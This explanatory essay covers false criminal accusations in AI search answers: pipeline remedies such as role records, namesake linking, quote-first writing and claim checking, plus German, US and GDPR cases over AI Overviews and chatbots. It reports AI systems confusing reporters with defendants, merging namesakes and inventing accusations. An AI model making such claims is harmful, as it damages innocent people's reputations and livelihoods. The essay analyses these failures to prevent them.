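A company can use an audit to measure how often its assistant accuses the wrong person. To lower that rate, developers can change each stage between the published page and the finished answer. Researchers have tested several such changes on general news, encyclopedia questions and research papers, but nobody seems to have tested whether any of them reduces false accusations in answers about crime.

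### Labeled names, roles and charges

Role errors are easiest to prevent before any search takes place, when the system stores the article. It can move the byline and picture credit out of the text and into fields of their own, as the newspaper-specific extractor of Dallabetta and colleagues does for authors. It can also list everyone in the story with a role and, for the accused, a legal status. For Rita's article, the record might look like this:

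| Person | Role | Words that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Rita | Reporter | "By Rita" |
| Ivan | Illustrator | "Illustration by Ivan" |
| Adam, 41 | Accused: charged on Monday, denies it | "Adam, 41, was charged on Monday"; "Adam denies it" |
| Unnamed widow | Alleged victim | "defrauding a widow" |
| Paula | Prosecutor | "prosecutor Paula told the court" |
| Wendy | Bank clerk who reported the transfers | "Wendy, a bank clerk, reported the transfers" |

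The unnamed widow gets a row in the record, and so should a defendant whose name the newspaper withheld, for example "unnamed man, 54, accused". Copilot seems to have attached the reporter Martin Bernklau's name to defendants like this when it falsely described him as a criminal. If the record lists the reporter and the unnamed man as two people, the model is less likely to confuse them.

The system has to keep each name's label when it splits the article, because repeating "Rita" without a label at the top of every passage could do more harm than having no record at all. The records would make the prompt only modestly longer. A 100-token record for each of 26 pages, the average number that ChatGPT consulted in Chen and Koudas's study, would add 2,600 tokens.

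Roles are harder to fill in than the byline. A newspaper knows who wrote and illustrated an article, but a person or a model has to read the text to work out that Wendy is not a suspect. The models that Vincent and colleagues tested usually failed to identify why a source was in a story, although much stronger models have since appeared. If the record falsely listed Wendy as the accused, every answer that relied on it could accuse her. Storing the article's words beside each role at least allows a later step to check it.

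A system can record a person's legal status more safely as a list of dated events than as a single label. If a jury acquits a defendant, the system can add the acquittal below the charge. When the latest event is old, the system can search for news of the case before answering. This requires extra searches, including some for cases that newspapers no longer cover.

### Separate records for namesakes

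Labels don't help when two correctly labeled people share a name. If a search brings up both the accused Adam and Adam the cellist, then before the system gives the two pages to the model, it has to decide whether they are about the same man. It can compare details near each name, such as age, place and occupation.

Age is more useful once the system converts it to a birth year. Someone who is *a* years old in an article from year *Y* was born in *Y* − *a* or the year before. If Rita's article and the concert listing both date from 2025, the accused man was born in 1983 or 1984 and the cellist in 1986 or 1987. A 2018 article about a 34-year-old Adam would fit the accused man, even though the ages in the two articles differ by seven years.

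One way to combine such clues is to multiply odds:

odds after = odds before × Pr(clue | same person) / Pr(clue | different people).

Suppose the system starts with even odds that the two Adams are one man. They live in the same town, which it expects in 90% of cases if they are the same person and in 30% if they aren't, so the odds rise to 3. But their birth years don't match. It expects a mismatch in only 2% of cases for one person, for example because of a misprint, and in 95% for two people. The odds fall to

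1 × (0.90 / 0.30) × (0.02 / 0.95) ≈ 0.06,

or a probability of about 6%, and the system keeps the men apart. Without the ages, the shared town alone would have given 75%, and a careless threshold would have merged them. These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to estimate real ones from articles whose subjects are known. The formula also assumes that the clues are independent.

The system should require strong evidence before treating two descriptions as the same person, since a wrong match can attribute crimes to an innocent person. With this stricter standard, the system may fail to recognize that two spellings of a name refer to the same person. When the pages contain too few details to decide, the system should describe each person separately or ask which one the user means.

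Linking can't reliably identify a person from a passage that contains only a surname, which may have been the problem in Ashley MacIsaac's case. It has to use details from the whole article and attach the person's identity to every passage. The published experiments with namesakes, such as AmbigDocs, don't show how well this would work for crime news, because they used Wikipedia instead of court reports.

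### Shortened text and lost sources

Some systems shorten the retrieved pages before the model writes its answer, because long prompts are slow and expensive. The simplest methods keep only the best passages or sentences. Others delete words that seem unimportant, or have a second model summarize the pages.

Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what this does to citations. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 944 factual questions from five retrieved passages each, shortened in different ways. An entailment checker then calculated citation precision twice, once against the shortened text that the model had read and once against the original passages:

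| What the model read | Share of the text kept | Precision against what it read | Precision against the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| Best passages | 20% | 69% | 69% |
| Selected sentences | 26% | 49% | 49% |
| Text with words deleted | 26% | 53% | 10% |
| Summary by another model | 8% | 86% | 12% |

Citations to the summaries looked excellent until the checker compared them with the originals. Mody calls this "attribution laundering," meaning that a claim is counted as supported because it agrees with text that another model wrote. In Adam's case, a summarizer might shorten the article to "Adam emptied a widow's account," dropping the source of the accusation before the answering model sees it. The answer then repeats that sentence and cites the summary, which does support it.

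The figures of 10% and 12% probably overstate the damage. Neither method recorded which original sentence its text came from, so a program had to search for one afterwards among ten candidates. It accepted a sentence only if it supported the shortened text by itself. The same checker chose these sentences and graded the citations, and no person checked the results. A second checker found a similar gap on 100 of the questions, scoring the citations at 78% against the summaries and 13% against the originals.

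The remedy is to select text instead of rewriting it, and to store where each selected sentence came from. But when about a quarter of the text was kept as selected sentences, the share of expected answers that the model gave fell from 34% to 26%. For a crime report, a developer could add a rule that whenever the program selects a sentence containing an accusation, it also keeps the words that name the speaker and any denial. Otherwise, a program that ranks sentences by relevance to "defrauded a widow" could easily leave out Adam's denial.

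### Quotations first, sentences second

A model can also lose track of which source supports a claim while it writes. Quote-first writing tries to prevent this by selecting the supporting words before writing each sentence. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. First, a model copies relevant excerpts from the documents word for word, and a program discards any excerpt it can't find in them. The model then groups the excerpts that belong in the same sentence. Finally, it writes a sentence from each group, with the group's excerpts as the citation.

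One group of quotes from Rita's article could contain "Adam, 41, was charged on Monday with defrauding a widow", and another could contain Paula's statement and Adam's denial. Neither group would contain an association from training that links Rita with fraud, so quote-first writing should reduce false claims that come from a model's memory. Such claims can still occur because the model writes the last step in its own words.

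The results depend on the task. When the quote-first system answered questions, people found full support for 94% of its sentences, compared with 88% for a model that wrote and cited in one step. When it summarized several news articles, it scored lower than the ordinary method, 80% compared with 89%. Checking the summaries took about half as long, 22 seconds instead of 47.

A later test on news summaries contradicts the second result. In *Attributable by Construction*, Guan (2026) had three annotators judge 255 claims from each system. They found full support for 82% of claims from Slobodkin and colleagues' method and 68% from the ordinary method, in which a model cites as it writes. The results probably differ because the ordinary method cited much more text in the 2024 study. There it cited whole articles, about 840 tokens per sentence, which often contain some support. In Guan's test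 it cited passages of about 95 tokens, and the annotators saw only those passages.

Guan's own system, CAMS, did best, with 89%, and annotators needed nine seconds per claim. CAMS prompts a model to list every small claim in an article with the exact words that support it. A program looks for those words and drops the claim if it can't find them. The system then merges equivalent claims from different articles, selects the important ones and writes each sentence from them.

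Choosing the quotations first may not explain most of the system's performance. Guan also tested a version that used the same claims but added the citations after writing. Its citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the full system. The bigger difference was that 11% of its sentences had no citation. Choosing the quotations first therefore mainly guarantees that every sentence has a citation, which helps a newsroom check each accusation but doesn't make the accusation true.

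Three of the errors in crime answers could survive in a system like this:

- **A wrong name.** Each claim has to make sense alone, so the model replaces "He emptied her account" with a claim that names the man. If it fills in Ivan, the claim falsely accuses the illustrator and still points to a real quotation. Guan lists wrongly restored names among the failures that remain.
- **A missing speaker.** The words "He emptied her account" do support "Adam emptied a widow's account", as long as nobody includes the rest of Paula's sentence.
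- **A namesake.** If two articles report fraud charges against two men called Adam, the claims may look identical, and CAMS would merge them into one claim with two sources. Linking has to come first.

A longer quotation would supply the missing speaker. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) sets a useful standard, under which a citation should leave out irrelevant parts of a sentence but keep the clause that names the subject, such as the reef when a user asks about a reef's date. In crime news, the citation would have to keep the name of the accused, the name or office of the accuser, and the verb that marks an allegation.

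Developers can also force a model to quote accurately. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document's identifier or a quotation. Inside a quotation, it allows only tokens that continue the text of the cited document. This prevents the model from inventing quotations, a fault that the EBU's journalists found in news assistants. But the model could still falsely write that Rita defrauded a widow and follow the claim with the accurate quotation "By Rita".

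The most cautious option is to show only quotations from sources, with no text written by the AI. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for research papers. Human annotators found it difficult to decide which words answered a query, and models also had trouble choosing quotations. On 100 query-passage pairs, the researchers' best model reached an F1 score of 54 out of 100 for selecting the same words as the annotators, and the best general-purpose language model scored 49.

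Even exact quotations can mislead. If a user asks who Martin Bernklau is and the system replies with a quoted sentence about a 54-year-old man who confessed, the user will probably think the man is Bernklau, who was only the reporter. A system that shows only quotations therefore still needs the record of each person's role.

A looser method extracts the most important sentences and has a model paraphrase them. B and colleagues found that analysts could trace these summaries to their sources more easily than ordinary summaries, including for newswire articles. Part of the advantage came from the test itself, because the extract behind each newswire summary was only about five sentences long and analysts saw three candidate sources for each summary sentence, which made the right one easy to find.

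A system can also attach sources to each sentence as it writes the answer. After each sentence, a classifier predicts whether the sentence needs no source, one or several, and a second program looks for the closest match in the documents. Readers can then check a sentence before the next one appears, and the system can stop after a bad one. But a program that always returns the closest match will also return one for a false sentence. For "Rita defrauded a widow", it would probably choose the sentence about the charge against Adam. To protect Rita, the program must be able to return no match when no source fits.

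### Checking each claim and deleting what fails

A system can check each claim about a person against its cited passage before anyone sees the answer, whatever method produced it. CAMS uses an entailment checker to test whether the quoted words support the whole sentence, then splits the sentence into small facts and tests each one. The second test is meant to catch a sentence like "Prosecutors charged Adam, a convicted thief, with defrauding a widow", where the source supports the charge but not the earlier conviction. If a sentence fails either test, CAMS tries up to two repairs, such as finding a better citation or rewriting the sentence, and deletes the sentence if they don't work.

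In Guan's study, removing this step lowered the share of claims that annotators found fully supported from 89% to 83%. The same step helped less when added to the model that cited as it wrote. That model produced many bad sentences, and deleting sentences raised its citation precision only from 59% to 64% while lowering its score for coverage of important content by about a quarter, from 0.66 to 0.49.

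Deleting sentences can also make an answer less fair. Suppose the checker approves Paula's accusation but rejects the sentence about Adam's denial, because the cited words "Adam denies it" don't show what he denies. Each remaining sentence is accurate, but the answer gives only the prosecutor's side. The system should therefore keep or delete an accusation and its denial together.

Some checks don't need a model. The system should block an accusation if the name in it doesn't appear in any cited page. This rule would have stopped AI Mode's false answer about the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s designer. If the name does appear, the system can look up the person's role in the stored record. The record lists Rita as the reporter, so a sentence that calls her the accused fails the check. The checker should also read the original passage, because a record or summary written by a model may contain the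 same mistake the checker is meant to find.

The full CAMS procedure costs about eight times as much as writing a summary in one step, and took 75 seconds instead of 10 in Guan's test, or about 35 when the program processed the articles in parallel. Few people would wait that long for every search result. But a search engine could reserve the procedure for answers that connect a named person with a crime. If those made up 5% of all answers, the average cost would be

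0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35

times the current one. Deciding which answers belong to the 5% would itself be a task for a classifier, and the false ones it overlooked would go out unchecked.

### Declining to name anyone

All these remedies depend on the sources containing the answer, so the system must also be able to report that they don't. If the press hasn't named a suspect, every name in the articles is wrong. Labels and checks can rule out the reporter, the illustrator and the detective, but a system that has to give a name may keep trying others until one passes the checks.

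When asked for a suspect's name, the system should first check whether any passage names a suspect, and give a name only if it can quote the words that do so. If it finds none, it can still report what is known about the case and explain that the articles don't name a suspect.

In a related step, *VeriCite* (2025) shows the model one passage at a time and asks for a "yes" or "no" on whether it helps to answer the question. A system could decline to answer when every passage gets a "no". But this test is too weak for crime news. An article about the disappearance of Cheryl Grimmer helps with a question about the suspect, yet AI Mode seems to have taken the designer's name from that sort of page.

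A refusal can also be wrong. One answer in Mody's study said that the retrieved documents didn't name the killer. It cited a summary that contained the same statement, with no link to the original passages. If the summarizer had dropped the killer's name, the refusal would have been false but looked well supported. The system should search the full articles before it reports that a name is missing. A checker that deletes every sentence without a supporting quotation would need an exception for refusals, because no single quotation can prove that a name is absent.

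Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer, as Pham and colleagues found with questions about namesakes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed at instead of declining, out of those it didn't answer correctly.

The hallucination rate *h* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The share of all questions it answers wrongly is therefore (1 − *a*) × *h*, where *a* is its accuracy. A model that answered 60% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 60% would answer 24% of all questions wrongly. A model that answered only 40% correctly but had a rate of 5% would answer only 3% wrongly.

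The test appears not to allow search, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* seems to list it as a test without tools, which fits its purpose of measuring models' knowledge. The rates therefore show how often a model guesses from memory, and an assistant with eight articles in its prompt might do better or worse. It could respond that the articles don't name a suspect. It could also pick one of the many names in them, which would seem less like a guess than making up a name. A company choosing a model for crime news should repeat the test with real articles that don't name the suspect.

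Such a test should include articles that do name the accused, because a model can avoid every false accusation by never answering. The assistants in the EBU's study rarely refused, so they could refuse more often before users would be likely to complain. Refusing is also sometimes better than searching further. In the Grimmer case, a system that kept searching might have found the name spoken in parliament and published it, although the press was legally barred from doing so.

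### Blocking a name

A company under pressure to stop a false accusation can block the accused person's name. A filter checks the question, the search results or the finished answer against a list of blocked names, and cuts off the answer when it finds a match. The filter takes little time to set up and works even if nobody knows what caused the error.

Blocking a name also stops true answers. If a company blocked Rita's name, users could no longer ask for her articles, and if it blocked Adam's to protect the cellist, they could learn nothing about the concert or the trial. The block would also stop answers about everyone else with the same name. An older version of ChatGPT responded to questions about Brian Hood with an error message, which kept users from seeing both the false accusation and the true story that he had exposed the bribery.

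Name filters can also miss misspellings. Global News spelled the fiddler's surname "MacIssac" in its headline about the false convictions, and a filter for the exact name "MacIsaac" would miss that. A filter that tolerated one wrong letter would catch it, but for a short name like Rita it would also block Rina. A list of names would not catch a false accusation against "the court reporter from Tübingen" that left out his name.

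Blocking makes most sense as an emergency measure, for the days between a complaint and a repair. A filter that blocked only sentences connecting the name with a crime would do less harm, because it would let through descriptions of the person's work, such as the cellist's concert listing. It would still suppress a correct report about the other Adam.

### The invented article in the combined design

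Suppose a user asks who defrauded the widow, and the search finds both Rita's article and the cellist's concert listing. With every remedy except blocking in place, the system would work as follows:

| Step | What the system does | Error it should catch | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Stores Rita as reporter and Ivan as illustrator | "Rita defrauded a widow", and the invented defendant "Ivan Adam" | A wrong role for Wendy, if the model misreads the text |
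| Linking | Compares the ages 41 and 38 and keeps the two Adams apart | A fraud charge against the cellist | A merger with a namesake whose age no article gives |
| Selecting | Keeps the charge, Paula's full sentence and the denial | An accusation without its source | A relevant sentence in an article that the search missed |
| Writing | Writes only from the selected words | A conviction "remembered" from training | A pronoun with the wrong name filled in |
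| Checking | Compares each claim with the original article | "A court convicted Adam" | A subtle change that the checker accepts |
| Declining | Sees that no court has decided who defrauded the widow | An answer that names Adam as the culprit | A question worded so that the system doesn't notice the assumption |

The answer could then read: "No court has decided that. Prosecutors charged Adam, 41, on March 3 with defrauding a widow. Prosecutor Paula told the court that Adam emptied the widow's account. Adam denies this."

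The steps protect people best when they fail for different reasons. If three of them each missed one false accusation in five, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 8 in every 1,000. If one model did all the work and misread the same sentence each time, up to 200 in every 1,000 could get through. A developer can reduce this risk by using plain programs for the byline, the ages and the search for names, and a different model for the final check. Nobody has published a test of the whole combination, so its real error rate is unknown.

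None of these steps catches an error caused by a missing report. If a jury acquitted Adam last week and the search didn't find news of the acquittal, the labels are still right, the quotations are exact, and the checker finds full support in Rita's article. A careful reader can see from the date in the answer that the charge may be outdated.

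## Who is responsible for a false accusation in an AI summary

If an AI search tool misreads Rita's article and falsely tells users that she defrauded a widow, Rita has no claim against her newspaper, because its report was accurate. She could sue the company behind the tool, but the company may respond that it only displays what other websites contain. Her chances can depend on whether a court treats the summary as the company's own statement or as a display of other people's statements.

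German law treats listing a page that contains a false statement very differently from making the statement. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a search engine has to act on a page it lists only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. Someone who makes a false and damaging statement is directly responsible for it, and a court can forbid them to repeat it even if nobody was careless.

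### The Munich judgment against Google

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich applied the stricter rule to AI Overviews in LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January, when someone typed the name of the house's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "fraud scheme". The resulting Overview began with "Yes" and falsely said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Six days later, another Overview falsely reported signs of fraud. Both explained how the supposed scheme worked and what readers should do about it. The Overviews had conflated the publishers with unrelated disreputable firms.

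The publishers' lawyer complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A similar Overview still appeared on February 10, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. A warning like this is more useful than deleting the text, because people who saw the false version can learn that it was wrong.

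The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements. They answered the question in new wording, under headings that none of the sources used, and, most importantly, they included claims that weren't on any of the linked pages. None of the links connected the publishers with the other firms, and the first source listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

The 2018 rule protects search engines because they can't investigate whether countless pages by strangers are lawful. The court found that this reason doesn't apply to an Overview, because Google can compare the Overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. This comparison doesn't require Google to find out what a publisher really did. Researchers make the same comparison when they test whether a cited page supports a claim.

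The court also worried about people in Rita's position. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never accused them. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for an Overview that proved false only on closer examination.

Google raised many other objections:

| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The publishers did not specify the search terms or the information behind the text. | Their application showed the exact Overviews, and Google's own autocomplete had suggested the search term. |
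| Google automatically displays other people's information and doesn't adopt it as its own. | Google introduced the AI, and only Google can influence its algorithms. |
| The complaints showed no obvious violation. Google couldn't know whether the companies were connected, and the Overviews barely named the publishers. | The violation didn't have to be obvious, because Google could check its sources. Readers could recognize both publishers. |
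| Links show users that the text is based on other websites, and users know they have to check AI answers. | The chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't remove liability for it. |
| Customers had complained online about undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changing names. | Reviews by unknown users don't prove that the claims are true, and none showed a link to the other firms. |
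| Liability would make AI in search impossible. | Google did not substantiate this, and people can search without Overviews. |
| The text no longer appears, so there is no risk of repetition and no urgency. | Google gave no binding promise backed by a penalty, and its algorithms could produce the text again. |
| Any ban should apply only in Germany. | EU rules on recognizing judgments extend its effect to other member states. |

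The argument about links matters most for AI search, since nearly every product provides them. The court compared users with people who read only the front page of a newspaper. In German press law, a headline that makes sense alone counts as a statement, even if the article inside corrects it. The Overview also made sense alone. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link themselves. It also mentioned that the text contained no warning that it might be unreliable. Further explanations were available only behind a three-dot menu. A prominent warning might therefore help Google in another case.

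Some of the accusations could have been unlawful even if a source had supported them. The Overview included the false claim that the publishers ignored written inquiries. Some customer reviews may have contained similar complaints, but the court still banned the claim because a company that makes a damaging factual claim has to show that it is true. By that reasoning, an Overview containing the sentence "Adam emptied a widow's account" could be unlawful even if it cited an article in which the prosecutor, Paula, says so. Attributing the accusation to Paula would probably be safer, although the court did not rule on such a case.

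The court treated the claim that the publisher was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion. The German constitution strongly protects opinions, but the court did not let that protection prevail because this opinion was based on a false connection. It also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the text came from an algorithm and so did not express anyone's conviction.

Google won on two smaller points. The publishers had not disproved the claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, and the court considered it too harmless to make Google prove it. Another statement the publishers objected to appeared in neither Overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs, and each new violation could cost it up to €250,000.

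The court left open whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained twice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement an Overview is. That seems true for the people accused too, since they mainly need a complaint to lead to a check.

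The judgment is an interim injunction rather than a final decision, and the case did not involve damages. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal. Google considers the ruling wrong and says most Overviews are accurate, according to Ferra.ru's *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах* (2026), a short report based on Reuters. No decision on an appeal appears to be public.

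### Rulings in Frankfurt, Berlin and Aachen

In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court had avoided the question that the Munich court answered. A group of doctors said an Overview about penis enlargement falsely described the operation as severing a hidden part of the penis and moving it outward. They argued that Google was abusing its market power, because users who read a wrong summary might never visit the doctors' websites. They didn't sue over their reputation, since the Overview made no claim about them.

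The court refused their application. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that competition law forbids only an "unreasonable" obstruction of other businesses, and the judges thought the context made the mistake less serious for an average reader. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges found the summary "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. They accepted that a false Overview could be an unlawful obstruction in another case, but did not decide whether the text was Google's own statement or a collection of other people's information.

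The Frankfurt and Munich rulings are therefore compatible. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* points out that they also concerned different facts, since only the Munich court had a documented falsehood before it. The Frankfurt ruling offers little to someone like Rita, because a reporter falsely accused of fraud loses her reputation rather than visitors to a website, and "Rita defrauded a widow" has no context that could make it harmless.

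Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court came closer to contradicting it. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company wanted to stop Google's Overviews and AI Mode from listing cheap imitations of its products by brand name. The court held that Google did not steer the content of these texts and only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. The Munich court, by contrast, had held that only Google could influence its AI's algorithms.

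However, the Berlin court was applying trademark law, under which a company is liable only if it uses a brand name in its own commercial communication. The perfume company also made clear that it was not complaining about Google's failure to act after a warning. Another court could follow both rulings by treating Google as the author of a false accusation but not as an advertiser of imitation perfume. Grünecker's lawyers see a sharper conflict between the rulings. They think the Berlin view better fits how AI search works in practice, because systems write each summary in response to a user's question, using information from other sites. That description fits a list of imitation perfumes well, but it fits the Munich Overviews less well because their most damaging claim came from no other site.

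The Aachen Regional Court followed Munich on September 24, 2026, in a case much closer to crime news. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the order. The claimant, a doctor, had been a professor at a university hospital until June. In August a colleague noticed that a search for the doctor's name and the German word for a suspension from work produced false claims in AI Mode that the doctor had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had fought several cases in the labor courts. All of these claims were about a different former professor. Pfitzer doesn't mention whether the two have similar names.

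The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would not act. A lawyer's letter in September didn't resolve the problem either, and other search terms produced similar texts. The court banned three versions of the answer less than four weeks after the colleague's discovery. The doctor had declared under oath that the claims were false, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

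Pfitzer reports that the court thought checking would have been easy. The judges wrote that if Google had confronted its own AI with the doctor's objections, it would have found that the statements were false. Asking the AI may have worked in this case, but it is a poor general test. When Suzgun and colleagues tested news chatbots, GPT-5 accepted most of the false details planted in questions. A model might also accept a false objection, such as one from a person with a real conviction who wants it forgotten. Comparing the answer with the cited articles, as the Munich court proposed, is more reliable.

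### Fault and harm in three American lawsuits

In the United States, liability can depend on who made the statement, because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for content that others provide. A person suing for defamation also normally has to show that the statement was false, that readers would understand it as fact, that the defendant was at fault to some degree and, in many cases, that the statement caused harm. Public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

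*Walters v. OpenAI* failed on all of these except falsity. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group as its chief financial officer, a post he had never held.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. According to yam News, the court found that Riehl did not believe the answer and that a reasonable reader in the same situation would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had harmed him. Warnings mattered to the first finding, because ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and OpenAI warned its users that answers could be wrong.

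The case offers limited guidance on AI search. ChatGPT did not retrieve the complaint before making the accusation, so there was no cited page to compare with the answer. The only known reader of the answer was a journalist who could look up the complaint and didn't believe what ChatGPT said. Some readers of the Overview about Ashley MacIsaac believed it and canceled his concert. The warnings are also harder to apply to a summary that opens with "Yes" and cites several websites.

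The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the claimants asked for different remedies. Walters sought damages, which require proof of fault. A German court can order a company to stop without finding fault, and that is the order the publishers sought against Google. To get damages, they would normally have had to show that Google was at least careless.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the court has not yet decided the questions of fault and harm. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had already sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and false answers in its AI. In October 2025 he sued Google, alleging that its Bard, Gemini and Gemma models had generated false accusations against him, including sexual assault. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware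 judge refused to end the case. According to yam News, the ruling did not determine whether the statements were false or whether Google was responsible for them.

Starbuck may have to prove actual malice, and he can't simply ask which Google employee knew the sentences were false, because Google did not write them in advance. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving malice "sensational", and the article's subtitle describes a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker". If the evidence consists of a chatbot's answers about Google, it is weak without independent proof, because Starbuck's own case is that these models produce false accusations. A complaint that Google received and ignored would be better evidence of what the company knew.

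Web search's role in Starbuck's case is also unclear. Gemini can search the web, but Gemma, a model that developers download, has no built-in search.

*Murray v. Alphabet*, a suit against Google's parent company, clearly involves a product that retrieves pages. A man in Utah alleges that an AI Overview falsely linked him to sex crimes. According to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, he says the accusations appeared only in the Overview and that Google's AI composed them. This claim resembles the Munich court's strongest reason for treating the text as Google's own. It would also weaken a Section 230 defense, because Google couldn't point to another website as the source of the accusation.

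Murray's claims of harm are unusually specific. According to the complaint, strangers questioned him in shops and gas stations, and his partner's family confronted him. The people who cleaned his home stopped coming after their mother read the accusations. He says he lost clients and contracts and may go bankrupt, and that many people believed Google over him when he explained that the accusations were false. If he can prove this, he will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. His claims have not yet been proven, and the case has moved to federal court.

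The solar company Wolf River Electric also sued over an AI Overview, and its case raises similar questions about lost business. As of November 15, 2026, none of the five disputes that yam News followed had ended with a court ordering an AI company to pay damages.

### Correcting a claim under data protection law

People in the European Union also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people. The Munich publishers couldn't use it because they are companies. The court noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law, but according to Pfitzer, the Aachen court protected the doctor under the German right to one's reputation. How the two fit together in such cases is not yet settled.

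Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have false information about themselves corrected, and Article 17 lets them demand its deletion in certain cases. The company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority free of charge or go to court. An authority can order a correction and impose a fine, but only a court can award compensation.

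Unlike Starbuck, someone who asks for a correction doesn't have to prove malice. Rita would need to show only that the answer is about her and that it is false. The duty to keep data up to date could also help Adam if a jury acquits him and a summary still describes him as a defendant.

The privacy group noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under these rules. In 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person. In 2025 noyb complained to Norway's authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. It also argued that a notice saying ChatGPT can make mistakes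 doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

An AI answer that says someone has a criminal record is a factual claim about that person, however the model produced it. An AI company could respond that its model stores numerical parameters rather than a file on Holmen, and that it only predicts likely words. This may explain why an error is hard to remove, but it is a weak defense of the answer. It is even weaker for AI search, where the company also holds the pages the model used.

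A data protection authority intervened to get the false answers about Martin Bernklau removed, but they came back after three days. Removing a page from search results is easier, because each page has an address that the search engine can put on a list of pages to leave out. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to stop showing certain pages in searches for their names. Lawyers call this delisting. The page stays online and can still appear in other searches.

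A generated claim has no fixed web address. Google's systems write a new Overview or AI Mode answer for every query, so the same answer may not appear twice, as LG Berlin II noted. A filter for the exact sentence "Rita defrauded a widow" would miss "The fraud was committed by the reporter Rita". The Aachen doctor had a similar problem when different search terms produced similar false texts.

There may also be no false page to remove, because a biography that merges two people can draw entirely on accurate sources. If Adam the cellist got Google to remove Rita's article from results for his name, the false charge might disappear from the summary. But people searching that name for news about the other Adam would no longer find her accurate report.

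OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers. People have to explain what is wrong and prove their identity, and the company decides case by case, yam News reports. A successful request doesn't remove the information from other websites or search engines. If a company blocks all answers about a person's name, it also blocks the true ones.

It is also hard to confirm that a correction has worked. One search for the name can show whether a page has been delisted, but an AI summary can change from one search to the next. By the same calculation as for the audits, even if the false claim is absent from 100 independent searches, it could still appear in up to about 3% of searches. If 1,000 people a month search for the name, up to 30 of them could still read the accusation. It therefore makes statistical sense that the Munich court refused to treat the matter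 as closed when the text disappeared.

A lasting correction may require the company to keep more information about the person. To prevent its system from merging Adam the cellist with the accused Adam again, the company has to store a note that they are different people. That note connects the cellist with a fraud case, if only to record that he has nothing to do with it. The cellist may reasonably want to know who can see the note and how long the company will keep it.
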